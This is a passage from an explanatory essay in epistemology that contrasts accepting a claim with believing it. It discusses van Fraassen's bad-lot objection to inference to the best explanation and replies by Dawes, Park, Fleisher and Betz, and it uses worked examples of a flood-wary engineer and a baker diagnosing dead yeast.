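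The engineer who chooses higher ground treats the claim about the flood as true in her reasoning. On Ross and Schroeder's account, she need not believe it, because she adopts the premise deliberately and could drop it, whereas a believer relies on a claim without deciding to. They also reject the philosopher Keith Frankish's proposal to explain belief partly as a policy of using a claim as a premise. They say that, on his proposal, someone could reasonably believe a claim while certain it was false, as long as they had adopted the policy and strongly wanted to keep to it. Cohen would say that this person accepts the claim.

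Wimmer (2021) argues that even Ross and Schroeder tie belief too closely to reasoning, because a person can believe a claim without being disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. Jackson (2021) instead separates acceptance from belief by classifying acceptance as an action rather than a mental state. Both views leave little room for the objection that acceptance collapses into belief, although the objector could reply that a person who accepts a claim often enough will acquire the disposition.

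A better way to tell belief from acceptance is to look at how each responds to evidence. Drawing on Soter, Fogal points out in *Reasons and Belief* that beliefs guide reasoning but also form and change in response to evidence. Suppose a new survey reduces the chance of a flood from one in four to one in ten. The engineer's confidence will fall when she reads it, whether she wants it to or not, but the premise "there will be a flood" will stay in her plans until she decides to remove it. If she had believed that a flood was coming, the survey would have affected that belief directly. Acceptance is therefore riskier in one respect, because the person has to remember to review it.

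### Promises and difficult decisions

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, tests acceptance on people who undertake something they are likely to fail at. Most people who quit smoking start again, often many times. Suppose you decide to quit and have no evidence that you will do better than others. Believing that you will succeed goes against the evidence, but Marušić says your decision isn't serious unless you believe it. A couple who know the divorce rate have the same problem when they promise to stay together for life.

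One way out would be to accept, without believing, that you will quit. Marušić argues that this doesn't work on either Cohen's or Bratman's account of acceptance. On Cohen's account, the problem remains because you still have to choose between accepting that you will quit, against the evidence, and accepting that you will probably fail, in which case your decision isn't serious. On Bratman's account, you could accept that you will quit in one context but not another, but a serious decision or a sincere promise has to hold across contexts. You can also accept something that isn't up to you, but you can't decide or promise that it will happen.

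Marušić imagines that you invite your friend Caitlin to a dinner party. You think she probably won't be able to come, but you accept for planning purposes that she will, so you set a place for her and cook enough food. You still couldn't sincerely promise your son, who adores her, that she will be there.

This looks right, but the example also helps the defender of acceptance. Marušić objects only to the promise, not to the extra place at the table. The engineer can likewise design for a flood, but she can't sincerely tell the people living by the river that one is coming. A person who accepts a claim without believing it may be entitled to use it in their own planning but not to assert it to anyone else.

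Marušić raises one worry that applies to planning. If you think you will probably smoke again, it is irrational to act as if you won't, and you should hedge. Setting a place for Caitlin and planning for a flood are already hedges. Buying a mice-only contract isn't, because it leaves the householder unprotected if the animal is something else. The householder's premise is therefore harder to defend than the engineer's, though the householder is far more confident than the engineer is.

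Marušić's own solution is that you should believe you will quit, despite the evidence, if it is rational to decide to quit. Quitting is up to you, so you should settle whether you will quit by deciding what to do rather than by predicting it. The engineer can't use this solution because floods aren't up to her, and neither can the householder, who can't decide that the animal is a mouse.

### "There will be a flood" or "there might be"

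Perhaps the engineer never needed to accept that there would be a flood. She believes that there might be one and wants to avoid the damage, which may be enough to explain what she does. Paglieri raises the same doubt about Bratman's cases.

On this reading, none of the three objections succeeds. The engineer can know from the river's history that there is a serious chance of a flood, so she satisfies the knowledge norm. She believes her premise, so it doesn't matter whether acceptance is distinct from belief. She isn't promising anything. She also makes the better choice by her own estimates, since raising the equipment has an expected cost $75,000 lower than moving to higher ground. She should therefore use "there might be a flood" as her premise when choosing among the three options.

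But she can't work out from that premise how to build the station. Once she has decided to raise the equipment, she has to decide how high to put the pumps, which doors to seal and where to run the cables. To do this, she would naturally take a flood of a certain height for granted and reason, "The water will reach three meters, so the control panel has to be above that." Although the chance of a flood is one in four, she gives the panel all the protection it would need in a flood, not a quarter of it.

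Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that she is relying on her knowledge that a lower panel will be ruined if the water reaches three meters. She does know this, and it helps to justify where she puts the panel. But to design the station, she also has to treat the flood as settled while she makes hundreds of small choices, and then spend money on the result, which goes beyond supposing that the flood will happen.

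She also couldn't replace every such premise with a probability. Ross and Schroeder, following the decision theorist Leonard Savage, point out that anyone who took account of every possibility would never finish the calculation. Even the engineer's table treats the $300,000 repair bill as certain, though it could easily be more or less. Ross and Schroeder use this point to explain why people need beliefs. When people have no belief that would simplify the problem, it also gives them a reason to adopt some premises deliberately, including ones they don't believe.

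So the distinction between acceptance and belief still holds, but a person who accepts a claim without believing it needs another justification for using it. The engineer has one when she designs the station, because she knows there is a real chance of a flood and has good reason to protect the equipment against it. The same knowledge doesn't justify using "there will be a flood" to choose the site, because that premise would lead her to spend more than the risk is worth. The householder may know that a mouse would explain the noises and the missing cheese better than anything else they have thought of. But to rely on "there is a mouse" when choosing a contract, they would need to show that being the best explanation is a good enough reason to set aside the 0.4 chance that the cause is something else.

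## Why might the best explanation not deserve belief?

A bakery's bread fails to rise, and the baker thinks of three possible causes: the yeast is dead, the kitchen is too cold, or someone added too much salt. The bread fails again on the next two days. Dead yeast now looks like the best explanation, since every batch used yeast from the same tub and few people would get the salt wrong three days in a row. If being the best explanation were reason enough for belief, the baker could believe the yeast is dead and buy more, and would not need to accept the explanation without believing it.

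Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), argued that it isn't reason enough, mainly because of the explanations that nobody has thought of.

### The best of a bad lot

The baker compared only the three hypotheses that came to mind, which left out others, such as a change in the flour. So even if the baker ranked the three correctly, the winner may be the best of a bad lot, a set of hypotheses that are all false. According to van Fraassen, to believe something is at least to consider it more likely true than false. To get from "dead yeast is the best of these three explanations" to "the yeast is dead", the baker therefore needs a further premise, that the truth is probably among the three, and comparing them can't establish that.

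An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose that after the first bad batch, the baker gives dead yeast a probability of 0.30, a cold kitchen 0.20, too much salt 0.10, and something else 0.40. The bread then fails again on the next two days. To update, the baker multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of those two failures if that hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.60.

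| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead yeast | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Cold kitchen | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Too much salt | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Dead yeast is much more probable than either of the other two named causes, but it is only as probable as "something else" and is more likely false than true. If the baker had left out the last row, the products would add up to 0.36 and the probability of dead yeast would be 0.67. The three named causes rank in the same order in both calculations.

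Van Fraassen's extra premise is necessary but not sufficient. The cause has a 0.60 chance of being one of the three, but the best of them has only a 0.40 chance. Van Fraassen makes a similar point about a horse race. Suppose you think one of six horses will probably win and that No. 1 is the best of them. You may still give No. 1 only about a one in six chance. If you look away and hear a great cheer at the finish, the best explanation may be that No. 1 has won, but you still wouldn't say that it had.

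The least secure number in the table is the 0.6 in the last row, because the baker can only guess how likely two more days of bad bread would be if the cause were something the baker hasn't thought of. With a guess of 0.2, the final probability of dead yeast would have been about 0.55.

Psillos took van Fraassen to be claiming that the truth probably lies outside the hypotheses people have considered. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the argument doesn't need this claim. Anyone who infers that the best explanation is true has to give a reason for thinking that the truth is among the hypotheses considered, and the critic only has to ask for that reason.

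Van Fraassen also made a bolder argument, which starts from the claim that many theories nobody has formulated explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. Most of them must be false, because they contradict one another. If we know nothing else that bears on whether ours is true, we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false group. Van Fraassen admitted he thought this argument had a flaw, and Ladyman and colleagues, who include van Fraassen, concede that it assumes too much about unknown rivals. They claim instead that the mere possibility of equally good rivals is enough to block the inference, and they point to real examples in physics, where Bohm's mechanics makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics. But they admit that physics may be unusual, and it is hard to see why explanations of events in a bakery would have the same problem.

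Van Fraassen grants that circumstances can force people to act on the best option they have, but denies that they can force people to believe it is a good one. So even if the baker has to choose something, that isn't a reason to believe the choice is a good one. Suppose a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the cold, which would almost certainly kill her. If she jumps, we can't conclude that she expected to get across.

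### Three attempts to dismiss the argument

Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén answers in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that a negation usually explains nothing. "The yeast is not dead" gives no reason for the bread to fail, so "the yeast is dead" would be the better explanation. But "the kitchen is too cold" would also be better than its own negation, and so would any other explanation, however implausible.

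Lipton also argued that critics can't say scientists are good at ranking theories but bad at thinking of true ones. Good rankings depend on background theories that are roughly true, and scientists had to think of those theories too. Dellsén replies that being "good at ranking" could mean ranking theories by how well the available evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. The two rankings can differ. Before the 1950s, geologists arguably had better evidence for fixed continents than for Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, although Wegener was closer to the truth. The critic grants only that scientists are good at ranking theories by the evidence, which they can do even when their background theories are badly wrong.

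The philosopher Jonah Schupbach objected that any form of reasoning gives bad results when given bad material. But the hypotheses being compared aren't premises of the inference. Dellsén imagines a householder who hears scratching and loses some cheese. The householder has never thought of a mouse and considers only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, so the premises are all true, but the conclusion that there was a prank is very unlikely.

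### Do explanatory virtues point to the truth?

Even if the true cause is among the baker's three, the baker still has to rank them, and may rely on virtues such as simplicity. Sometimes there is a good reason to do so. Dead yeast is a simpler explanation for three ruined batches than a cold kitchen on Monday, spilled salt on Tuesday and a failed oven on Wednesday. Mishaps like these are rare and unrelated, so three in a row would be very unlikely.

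It is harder to say why simplicity should indicate truth in general. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that the universe is probably simple, which would make simple explanations more likely to be true. Van Fraassen replies that a "simple" universe could be one that has a simple structure or one that people find easy to describe. Our past successes are poor evidence that the universe is easy to describe, because we have succeeded only with the kinds of description we can produce. He compares us to a frog that notices small moving objects but hardly anything that stays still, so its success at catching flies doesn't show how many motionless predators are watching it.

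A simple structure can also have complicated parts. The living descendants of Geoffrey of Monmouth, a twelfth-century writer, are easy to pick out by their ancestry but would be very hard to describe by where they live and their blood types. So even in a simple universe, the true account of the part we are studying may not be simple.

Some virtues on Lipton's list, such as precision and mechanism, lower the probability of an explanation. A detailed account of how chemicals in cigarettes damage DNA and cause cancer is a better explanation than the bare claim that smoking causes cancer. But as *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* points out, it can't be more probable, because it includes the bare claim and adds more that could be wrong.

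Simplicity may still be hard to do without. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) describes three ways to construct rival theories that fit the same evidence as a given set of physical laws, and proposes simplicity as the tie-breaker. It also argues that induction depends on simplicity. If so, someone who gives simplicity no weight will have trouble justifying ordinary predictions as well as inference to the best explanation. But the paper treats simplicity as a vague guide that doesn't rest on anything more basic. That may be enough to justify preferring one law of physics to another, though the baker would still not know how much weight to give simplicity.

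### When background knowledge makes a good lot likely

Psillos's main reply to van Fraassen was that what scientists already know rules out most of the possible hypotheses, so the truth may well be among those that remain. A baker with thirty years' experience, for example, knows most of the things that can go wrong with bread. Suppose this baker gives "something else" a starting probability of only 0.10 and raises the other three explanations proportionally, to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. After the same evidence, the probability of dead yeast is 0.60 instead of 0.40. Dead yeast doesn't explain the bad bread any better than before, but the experienced baker has better reason to think that the list of explanations is nearly complete.

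Ladyman and colleagues object that this reply begs the question when the background knowledge consists of scientific theories, because the usual arguments for believing those theories are themselves inferences to the best explanation. This is a serious problem for someone defending belief in atoms, but it matters less for the baker, who has often found the cause of a bad batch by changing one thing at a time.

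In *Phylogenetic Inference to the Best Explanation and the Bad Lot Argument*, Quinn (2022) discusses systematics, the study of how species are related. Biologists in this field generate the list of possible explanations from background knowledge, by assuming that species share common ancestors. If three species arose through two successive splits, for example, there are exactly three possible family trees, depending on which two species are most closely related, and one of the three must be right. Quinn adds that the biologists still face a related difficulty in character analysis, which includes deciding which features of the organisms to compare. A complete list of hypotheses doesn't guarantee good evidence for choosing among them.

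In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) thinks that only facts about the subject justify such inferences, and that no general rule makes a hypothesis credible because it is the best explanation. In Norton's reconstruction, scientists first show that one hypothesis does better than its rivals. Either the evidence contradicts a rival, or the rival requires a further assumption that no evidence supports, which Norton calls an "evidential debt". If the baker's thermometer showed a normal temperature on all three days, for instance, anyone who still blamed a cold kitchen would have to assume that the thermometer was faulty.

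Scientists then conclude that an explanation better than its listed rivals is the best of all. Norton calls this the fragile step, and considers it safest when background facts show that no other candidates remain. Otherwise people have to trust that whoever drew up the list was inventive enough to include every serious possibility.

Norton also reinterprets Lipton's favorite case, Semmelweis and childbed fever. When Semmelweis had the doctors disinfect their hands, he was careful to change nothing else that could account for the fall in deaths. Norton says that Semmelweis was simply using John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which didn't require him to judge which explanation was loveliest. According to that method, if two situations differ in only one respect and the effect occurs in only one of them, that respect is the cause.

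Norton is wary of everyday examples because the right answer is usually obvious, as it is with bootprints in fresh snow. The mouse in the wall may mislead in the same way, since most readers already know that mice are common and that cheese can't move by itself.

Davey (2024) proposes a different remedy in *There Are No Bad Lots*. People could draw the inference only once they had certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. Davey accepts that this delays the inference until fairly late in an inquiry. That delay is reasonable if the aim is to believe only what one should, but the baker may have to order ingredients long before then.

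### Belief without a high probability

The philosopher Alan Musgrave conceded that being the best explanation doesn't show a hypothesis to be true, or even probably true, but argued that it can still be reasonable to believe it. Musgrave distinguished the act of believing from the content of the belief. A person may have a good enough reason to believe something even if that reason doesn't show that what they believe is true. Dawes sets out the resulting argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

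- (a) Someone observes a surprising fact, E.
- (b) A hypothesis, H, would explain E in a satisfactory way.
- (c) None of the rivals that people have thought of would explain E equally well.
- (d) When the best available explanation of a fact is satisfactory, it is reasonable to believe it.
- (e) Therefore, it is reasonable to believe H.

A bad lot doesn't directly refute this argument, because people can reasonably believe things that turn out to be false. The difficulty is with (d). Believing that the yeast is dead means regarding that as true, and Dawes doesn't see what reason the baker has to do so if the evidence doesn't even make it probable. Dawes also points out that scientists work with both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although they seem inconsistent. It would be odd to say that someone who sees the conflict can reasonably believe both.

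Musgrave could rule out the prank theory of the missing cheese by saying it isn't "satisfactory". But as Dellsén notes, nobody has given a proper account of what makes an explanation satisfactory. If a satisfactory explanation has to be probable, Musgrave's argument depends on the premise it was supposed to avoid. If a satisfactory explanation only has to account neatly for the facts, dead yeast counts as one at a probability of 0.40.

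*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* proposes, more modestly, that explanatory virtues can make a hypothesis more worthy of belief without making it more probable. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Your phone is missing, and either Jake or Barbara stole it. In one version, all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91. In the other, you have no such statistic, but you discover that someone had emailed you photographs that prove Jake committed a crime, and suppose this also brings your credence to 0.91. Many people would say that in the second version, but not the first, you may believe Jake did it. According to the paper, this is because Jake's motive helps you understand the theft. For instance, you can see that he probably wouldn't have stolen your phone if there had been no photographs.

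The paper explains why understanding should matter by using Hannes Leitgeb's view that justified belief requires a credence that is both high and stable, meaning that it would stay high if the person learned any of the things they consider possible. Explanations that tie many facts together may be stable in this way. When astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, which explained so much else, and found Neptune when they looked for another planet.

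The phone example doesn't clearly show that explanation makes the difference. Buchak also describes a version in which an eyewitness who is right 90 percent of the time says that Jake took the phone. You may believe the witness, even though you've learned nothing about why Jake took it. Perhaps the difference comes from having evidence about Jake in particular rather than about men in general.

In any case, the proposal does little to help the baker, because the paper allows that a low credence can still rule out belief. The paper does mention a more helpful view from John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who hold that people can justifiably believe things they consider less than 50 percent likely. On that view, van Fraassen was wrong about what belief requires, and the baker might be entitled to believe that the yeast is dead. But that belief would be so weak that the baker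 would still need another reason to rely on it.

### When the evidence is enough

Davey (2023), in *On Inferring Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that people often don't need to rank explanations. Davey imagines coming home to find a houseplant torn up, pawprints around it, and a dog cowering in the corner with soil on its nose. Given what everyone knows about dogs, this evidence by itself justifies believing that the dog did it. Davey calls this immediate explanatory inference. The belief doesn't depend on a comparison with other explanations, so the objection that the best explanation may only be the best of a bad lot doesn't apply.

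Rival explanations can still undermine the belief. If you learned that a burglar in the neighborhood uproots plants and frames dogs, you would have to look further. A critic might say you had therefore been assuming all along that there was no such burglar. Davey replies that the mere possibility of error isn't a reason for doubt, and that people need to consider a rival only when they have some reason to take it seriously. This seems right about the dog, but there is no rule for telling which cases are like it. Davey accepts this and says people usually settle such disagreements by finding more evidence.

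In Davey's view, some famous inferences to the best explanation were only reasonable conjectures when people first made them. In 1905, Einstein's special theory of relativity explained earlier experiments with light more simply and elegantly than its rivals. But physicists did not precisely measure its most surprising effects, such as moving clocks running slow, until 1938 and 1941. Davey thinks belief in the theory was not justified in 1905, although the theory was well worth pursuing.

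The baker can do something similar on a smaller scale. Live yeast froths when stirred into warm water with a little sugar. Suppose this test is right 95 percent of the time, whatever else may be wrong with the bread. If the yeast doesn't froth, the probability that it is dead rises from 0.40 to about 0.93, and the probability of "something else" falls from 0.40 to about 0.05. The baker doesn't have to work out what else might have gone wrong, because live yeast would probably have frothed whatever the other cause was.

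The best explanation deserves belief when it is highly probable, not just more probable than each of its rivals, and likely to stay that way as more evidence comes in. For that, people need either good grounds for thinking that their list of hypotheses is nearly complete, or evidence that would be very surprising on any other explanation, including those they haven't thought of. They also need to base their ranking on facts about the subject, not just on a liking for tidy explanations. For example, a baker who has tested the yeast and seen it fail to froth can believe that it is dead. If the baker has to place an order in five minutes and has no time for the test, dead yeast is only the best of three explanations, with a credence of 0.40. The baker then can't justifiably believe that the yeast is dead, and can use it as a premise only by accepting it.

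## Does being the best explanation earn a claim acceptance?

The baker who has to place an order in five minutes can't justifiably believe that the yeast is dead. But according to Dawes, anyone who wants to know why the bread failed ought to accept the best available explanation, provided it is satisfactory, whether or not they believe it.

If Dawes is right, comparing explanations can give people a reason to use one as a premise without giving them a reason to believe it. But Dawes had scientists in mind, and a scientist who accepts a theory usually has different aims from a baker placing an order.

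### Dawes's argument

Dawes takes part of the definition of acceptance from Cohen and part from Lehrer. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise when reasoning about what is true or what to do, in any domain where it might apply, with the goal of attaining knowledge. A defense lawyer's acceptance of a client's innocence doesn't count, because the lawyer has a different goal and can stop accepting the claim when the trial ends.

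With this definition, Dawes rewrites Musgrave's five-line argument for believing the best explanation. Lines (a) to (c) stay the same: there is a surprising fact, a hypothesis H would explain it satisfactorily, and no rival that people have thought of would do so equally well. The last two lines become:

- (d) When the best available explanation of a fact is satisfactory, we ought to accept it.
- (e) Therefore, we ought to accept H.

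Musgrave wrote "it is reasonable to believe" in both places. Dawes prefers "ought" because "reasonable" may only mean that believing is permitted. When it is unclear which of two theories is better, two scientists can reasonably accept different ones. But a scientist who has identified one theory as the best ought to accept it. Dawes compares this "ought" to the one in "If you want to become a good pianist, you ought to practice every day." Someone with a goal ought to take the means most likely to achieve it, and is irrational not to. Dawes assumes that science aims at knowledge, so line (d) depends on whether accepting the best explanation is the best way to get knowledge.

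Like Musgrave, Dawes doesn't say what makes an explanation satisfactory. High probability can't be the standard, because Dawes concedes that the best explanation may not be highly probable. A neat but false explanation could therefore still count as satisfactory.

### Why prefer simple and testable theories?

Dawes relies on William Lycan's 1988 book to connect the explanatory virtues with knowledge. Lycan doubts that anyone can prove to a skeptic that simple or broad theories are more likely to be true, so he tries instead to explain why people like them. He imagines that a skillful and kind Mother Nature designed us to form the most useful beliefs, and describes five preferences she would have given us, each of which applies when other things are equal.

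| Prefer a theory that... | Why Mother Nature would approve |
|---|---|
| is simpler | It is easier to work with and leaves less room for error |
| explains more | People get more use out of one theory |
| is easier to test | People can find out if it is false |
| leaves fewer messy questions unanswered | Beliefs guide people like maps, and paths that lead nowhere are no help |
| fits better with what people already have reason to believe | Changing many beliefs takes energy and resources |

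Mother Nature could stand for natural selection, but Dawes doesn't insist on it. Even if she is fictional, the table lists reasons why theories with these features are useful. Dawes concludes that they are also the theories most likely to increase our knowledge, which is a reason to accept them until we find better ones.

That conclusion is stronger than most of the table supports. Saving energy is a good reason to keep old beliefs, but it isn't obviously a way of learning anything. If simpler theories are less likely to be wrong, then simplicity is some evidence of truth, which Dawes was trying to do without. If Lycan means only that people make fewer mistakes when using a simple theory, then simplicity helps them apply the theory correctly, whether or not it is true.

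Testability is the best support for Dawes's view. Dead yeast is a good hypothesis to start with because the baker can test it with warm water and sugar and will learn something from either result.

But the baker only has to suspect that the yeast is dead to run that test, not accept it, and suspicion was enough for Peirce too. Dawes needs cases in which people have to rely on a hypothesis to make progress, and science has plenty of them. Physicists use established theories to design their instruments and interpret the readings, and they would get little done if they merely suspected that each theory was true. The argument is therefore stronger for a theory that supports much further research than for an explanation of three bad batches of bread.

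Dawes compares accepting a theory to choosing a route up a mountain. A climber who wants to reach the summit ought to take the route most likely to lead there. The comparison also shows why Dawes doesn't regard theories as mere tools. A hammer doesn't represent the things people make with it, but a route is part of the mountain, and a climber who follows it to the end may turn out to be at the summit. Similarly, an accepted theory may turn out to be true.

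### Accepting theories that are hard to believe

According to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, nobody can determine both the position and the momentum of a subatomic particle. Dawes imagines a physicist who can't bring herself to believe this. She suspects that some hidden variable, if known, would let physicists predict both quantities precisely. She still ought to accept quantum mechanics, because nothing else available explains the behavior of these particles as well, and she ought to use it in her further reasoning about them.

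It is less clear how someone could accept a theory they know is partly wrong. If acceptance aims at truth, accepting a claim one believes to be false seems impossible. Dawes agrees that this is impossible for simple claims, but not for whole theories. Physicists treat surfaces as frictionless and fluids as continuous, and they sometimes keep working with a theory that has made a false prediction. When Galileo left air resistance out of his laws of motion, he was still pursuing the truth, though indirectly.

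The apparent conflict between general relativity and quantum mechanics is a problem for Dawes as well as Musgrave, because Dawes holds that people shouldn't accept a claim that contradicts one they already accept. Dawes answers that physicists accept both theories provisionally, in the hope that someone will remove the inconsistency, but couldn't believe both in the same way.

Park (2015), in *Accepting Our Best Scientific Theories*, replies that physicists could believe both theories are approximately true. If Bill Clinton is exactly 180 centimeters tall, "he is 181.1 centimeters tall" and "he is 179.9 centimeters tall" contradict each other, but both are nearly right. Park adds that a conflict between two theories in physics is no reason to stop believing in evolution or plate tectonics.

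This is a good answer to the argument from inconsistency, but it gives no reason to think that the best explanation is approximately true. In Park's own example, John and Jane are both in London. If John takes a few steps toward Paris, he is closer to Paris than Jane is, but he still isn't close to it. Likewise, a theory can be closer to the truth than its rivals and still be far from the truth.

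### Can acceptance lead to knowledge?

Park also argues that acceptance can't achieve the goal Dawes sets for it, because nobody can know something without believing it. If scientists only accept their theories, they will never know that the theories are true, however strong the evidence becomes. Suppose that special relativity is true and physicists have adequate reason to believe it. Those who believe it know that the speed of light is the same in different frames of reference, while those who merely accept it don't. Park concludes that believing our best theories is a better means to knowledge than accepting them.

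But the physicists in this example already have adequate reason for belief. Dawes is advising people whose only reason to believe a theory is that it explains the facts better than its rivals. They can accept it now and come to believe it when they have better evidence, so it is no objection that they don't believe it yet. For example, a baker who accepts that the yeast is dead can test it. If she sees no froth, she can then believe that it is dead, and may well know it.

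Park's objection is stronger against a remark at the end of Dawes's paper. Dawes allows that people may never have reason to think their knowledge has grown. If they never do, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that accepting the best explanation is a good means to knowledge. By contrast, we can advise a pianist to practice every day because we have heard other pianists improve by doing so.

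### Must a premise persuade other people?

According to Park, a premise can't persuade others if the person using it doesn't believe it. He imagines Einstein predicting from general relativity that stars will seem to change their relative positions during a solar eclipse. Critics ask whether Einstein believes that spacetime is curved near a massive object. If Einstein says no, Park expects them to dismiss the prediction without checking it. They might still believe the prediction for an independent reason, such as the theory's record of success, but Einstein's premise wouldn't have helped convince them.

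Scientists often don't accept a claim just because it is the best explanation available. *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright 2021) describes the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In a private letter of 1910, Bragg called this only the best model anyone could devise at the time. The theory was false, but it led other physicists to study X-rays.

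Bragg's main critic, Charles Barkla, worked with lower-energy X-rays, which behaved more like waves. According to Dang and Bright, physicists eventually learned from the conflict between the two men's results that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced.

But Bragg's readers hadn't seen his letter, so they may have thought he believed his theory. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* offers a more direct reply to Park. In a 2016 paper, the biologist Greger Larson and his colleagues asserted that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that a bold answer would be 7 out of 10, and that the decisive evidence was missing. Fleisher thinks this falls short of full belief, though some philosophers might count it as belief. Either way, Larson could admit serious doubts and remain a respected advocate of the theory.

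Even if Park were right about audiences, a person can reason from a premise without an audience. For example, the baker can order yeast without first convincing anyone.

### Does explaining without believing mislead people?

Park argues that people shouldn't explain things with theories they don't believe. Suppose a lung cancer patient sues a tobacco company. The company's lawyer doubts that the company is innocent, but tells the jury that radon, not smoking, caused the cancer. In Park's view, the lawyer can't say this without intending to deceive, because the jurors may come to believe something the lawyer doesn't. Park objects in the same way to a physicist who explains an experiment with a version of quantum mechanics he doubts. Park compares both to a cult leader who explains the world with a god he doesn't believe in, while his followers hand over their property.

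Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that sincerity doesn't always require belief. If I tell you to go home while wanting you to stay, I am insincere, even if I believe you will go. Fleisher thinks being sincere means intending not to deceive others or misrepresent oneself. Researchers expect one another to defend theories they aren't sure of, so a speaker who defends one at a conference needn't be deceiving anybody.

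Fleisher extends this freedom to only some of what researchers say. Imagine that a biologist, Gerry, reports that a test on fossil DNA gave a certain result, and concludes that people domesticated dogs twice. Her colleagues will argue about the conclusion, as she expects them to. But they will normally take her word for the test result and add it to their evidence, so she needs much stronger grounds for reporting it.

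Dethier (2022) argues in *Science, assertion, and the common ground* that scientists follow the same rules for assertion as everyone else, but that what they can properly say depends on what their listeners take for granted. Suppose Kim and Mira assume one claim for the sake of argument, and Mira works out that a second follows from it. She can state the second claim without repeating the first, because Kim knows what they have assumed, but someone who walked in at that moment might misunderstand her.

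The same thing can happen with a scientific paper. Dethier imagines Edward, a climate scientist with a new method that seems to show that humans have contributed less to global warming than people thought. Edward and his colleagues know from thirty years of earlier research that the method is probably at fault. But Edward knows that certain news outlets search journals for results like his. If he publishes the result without qualifying it, he will mislead their audiences, and Dethier thinks that would be wrong. Dang and Bright similarly hold that reports to policy-makers have to meet a different standard from papers that scientists write for each other.

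So Park's complaint is fair when listeners can't tell that the speaker accepts the explanation without believing it. The speaker can fix this by telling them, as when the baker says to an assistant, "Dead yeast is the best explanation I have." Park would object that this only describes an explanation and leaves a puzzled listener puzzled, but the assistant now knows what to order and how far to trust the diagnosis.

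### Is Dawes's theory the best of a bad lot?

On Dawes's account, using a claim as a premise is part of accepting it. Park sketches a rival account on which the disposition to use the claim is a separate mental state that often accompanies acceptance. Dawes would have to show that his account is better. Even then, Park says, his account might be the best of a bad lot, and Dawes would have no reason to believe it.

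Much of Dawes's account doesn't face this problem, because Dawes says he isn't describing how people ordinarily use the word "accept". He picks out one attitude and names it. Park can pick out another, but the two definitions don't compete to explain the same fact. The claim that people *ought* to accept the best explanation isn't a definition, but Dawes defends it by arguing about means and ends rather than by saying that it explains something better than its rivals do.

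Dawes could also accept his theory without believing it. Fleisher proposes something similar in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*. Conciliationism is the view that people should become less confident when others who are equally well placed to judge disagree with them. Many capable philosophers reject this view, so its defenders seem bound to lose confidence in it. Fleisher suggests that they can keep advocating the view and working with it without believing it.

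This answer is consistent, but if Dawes only accepts that we ought to accept the best explanation, he is offering the baker no more than a promising theory about what to rely on. The baker could reasonably want more than that before risking the bakery, though it may be enough for a seminar discussion.

### Robust positions in a debate

Betz (2011), in *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism*, argues for a similar conclusion from a different goal. Betz thinks that people in a debate have reason to want a robust position, one that they are unlikely to have to abandon as the debate goes on. The argument has three premises:

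1. Accepting the best explanation makes a person's position more robust than accepting any other available explanation would.
2. It is reasonable to make one's position as robust as possible.
3. People should accept one of the available explanations.

So it is reasonable to accept the best explanation. Betz restricts the argument to explanations that, together with suitable further assumptions, logically imply the evidence.

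Each claim in a debate can be marked true or false. A set of marks covering every claim is coherent if equivalent claims get the same mark, contradictory claims get opposite marks, and no argument has true premises and a false conclusion. A position's robustness is the number of coherent sets that include it divided by the total number of coherent sets. If everyone agrees on the evidence and the background knowledge, both counts include only the sets that mark those claims true.

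These fractions behave much like probabilities, so Betz can use Bayes's theorem. A hypothesis's score after the evidence is considered is proportional to its prior score multiplied by the degree to which it implies the evidence. Betz argues that scope, precision, simplicity and unification increase this degree of implication, and that initial plausibility increases the prior score.

Betz applies this to Semmelweis's work on childbed fever. The evidence includes the difference between the two wards, the effect of disinfecting hands, and the death of a colleague who developed similar symptoms after cutting his finger during an autopsy. Betz scores three hypotheses, which he assumes exclude one another. The last row follows from the other three.

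| Position | Robustness, given the evidence |
|---|---|
| Epidemic influences control the fever | 0.17 |
| Injuries from rough examinations control it | 0.23 |
| Matter from corpses controls it | 0.30 |
| None of these does | 0.30 |

Semmelweis's hypothesis beats both of its rivals, as Betz wanted. But rejecting all three hypotheses is just as robust as accepting the best one. The case for accepting Semmelweis's hypothesis therefore depends on the third premise, that people should accept one of the available explanations. Betz acknowledges that this premise won't always hold. Someone who prefers to remain agnostic, or sees no urgent need to explain the evidence, can reject the premise and avoid the conclusion.

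A smaller example shows the deeper problem behind the tie. Take three claims: the yeast is dead, there was a full moon, and the bread failed. The only argument connecting them is that if the yeast is dead, the bread will fail. There are six coherent ways to mark these claims true or false. Dead yeast is true in two of them and the full moon in three. Once everyone agrees that the bread failed, four ways are left, and each hypothesis is true in two, even though dead yeast implies the evidence and the full moon explains nothing.

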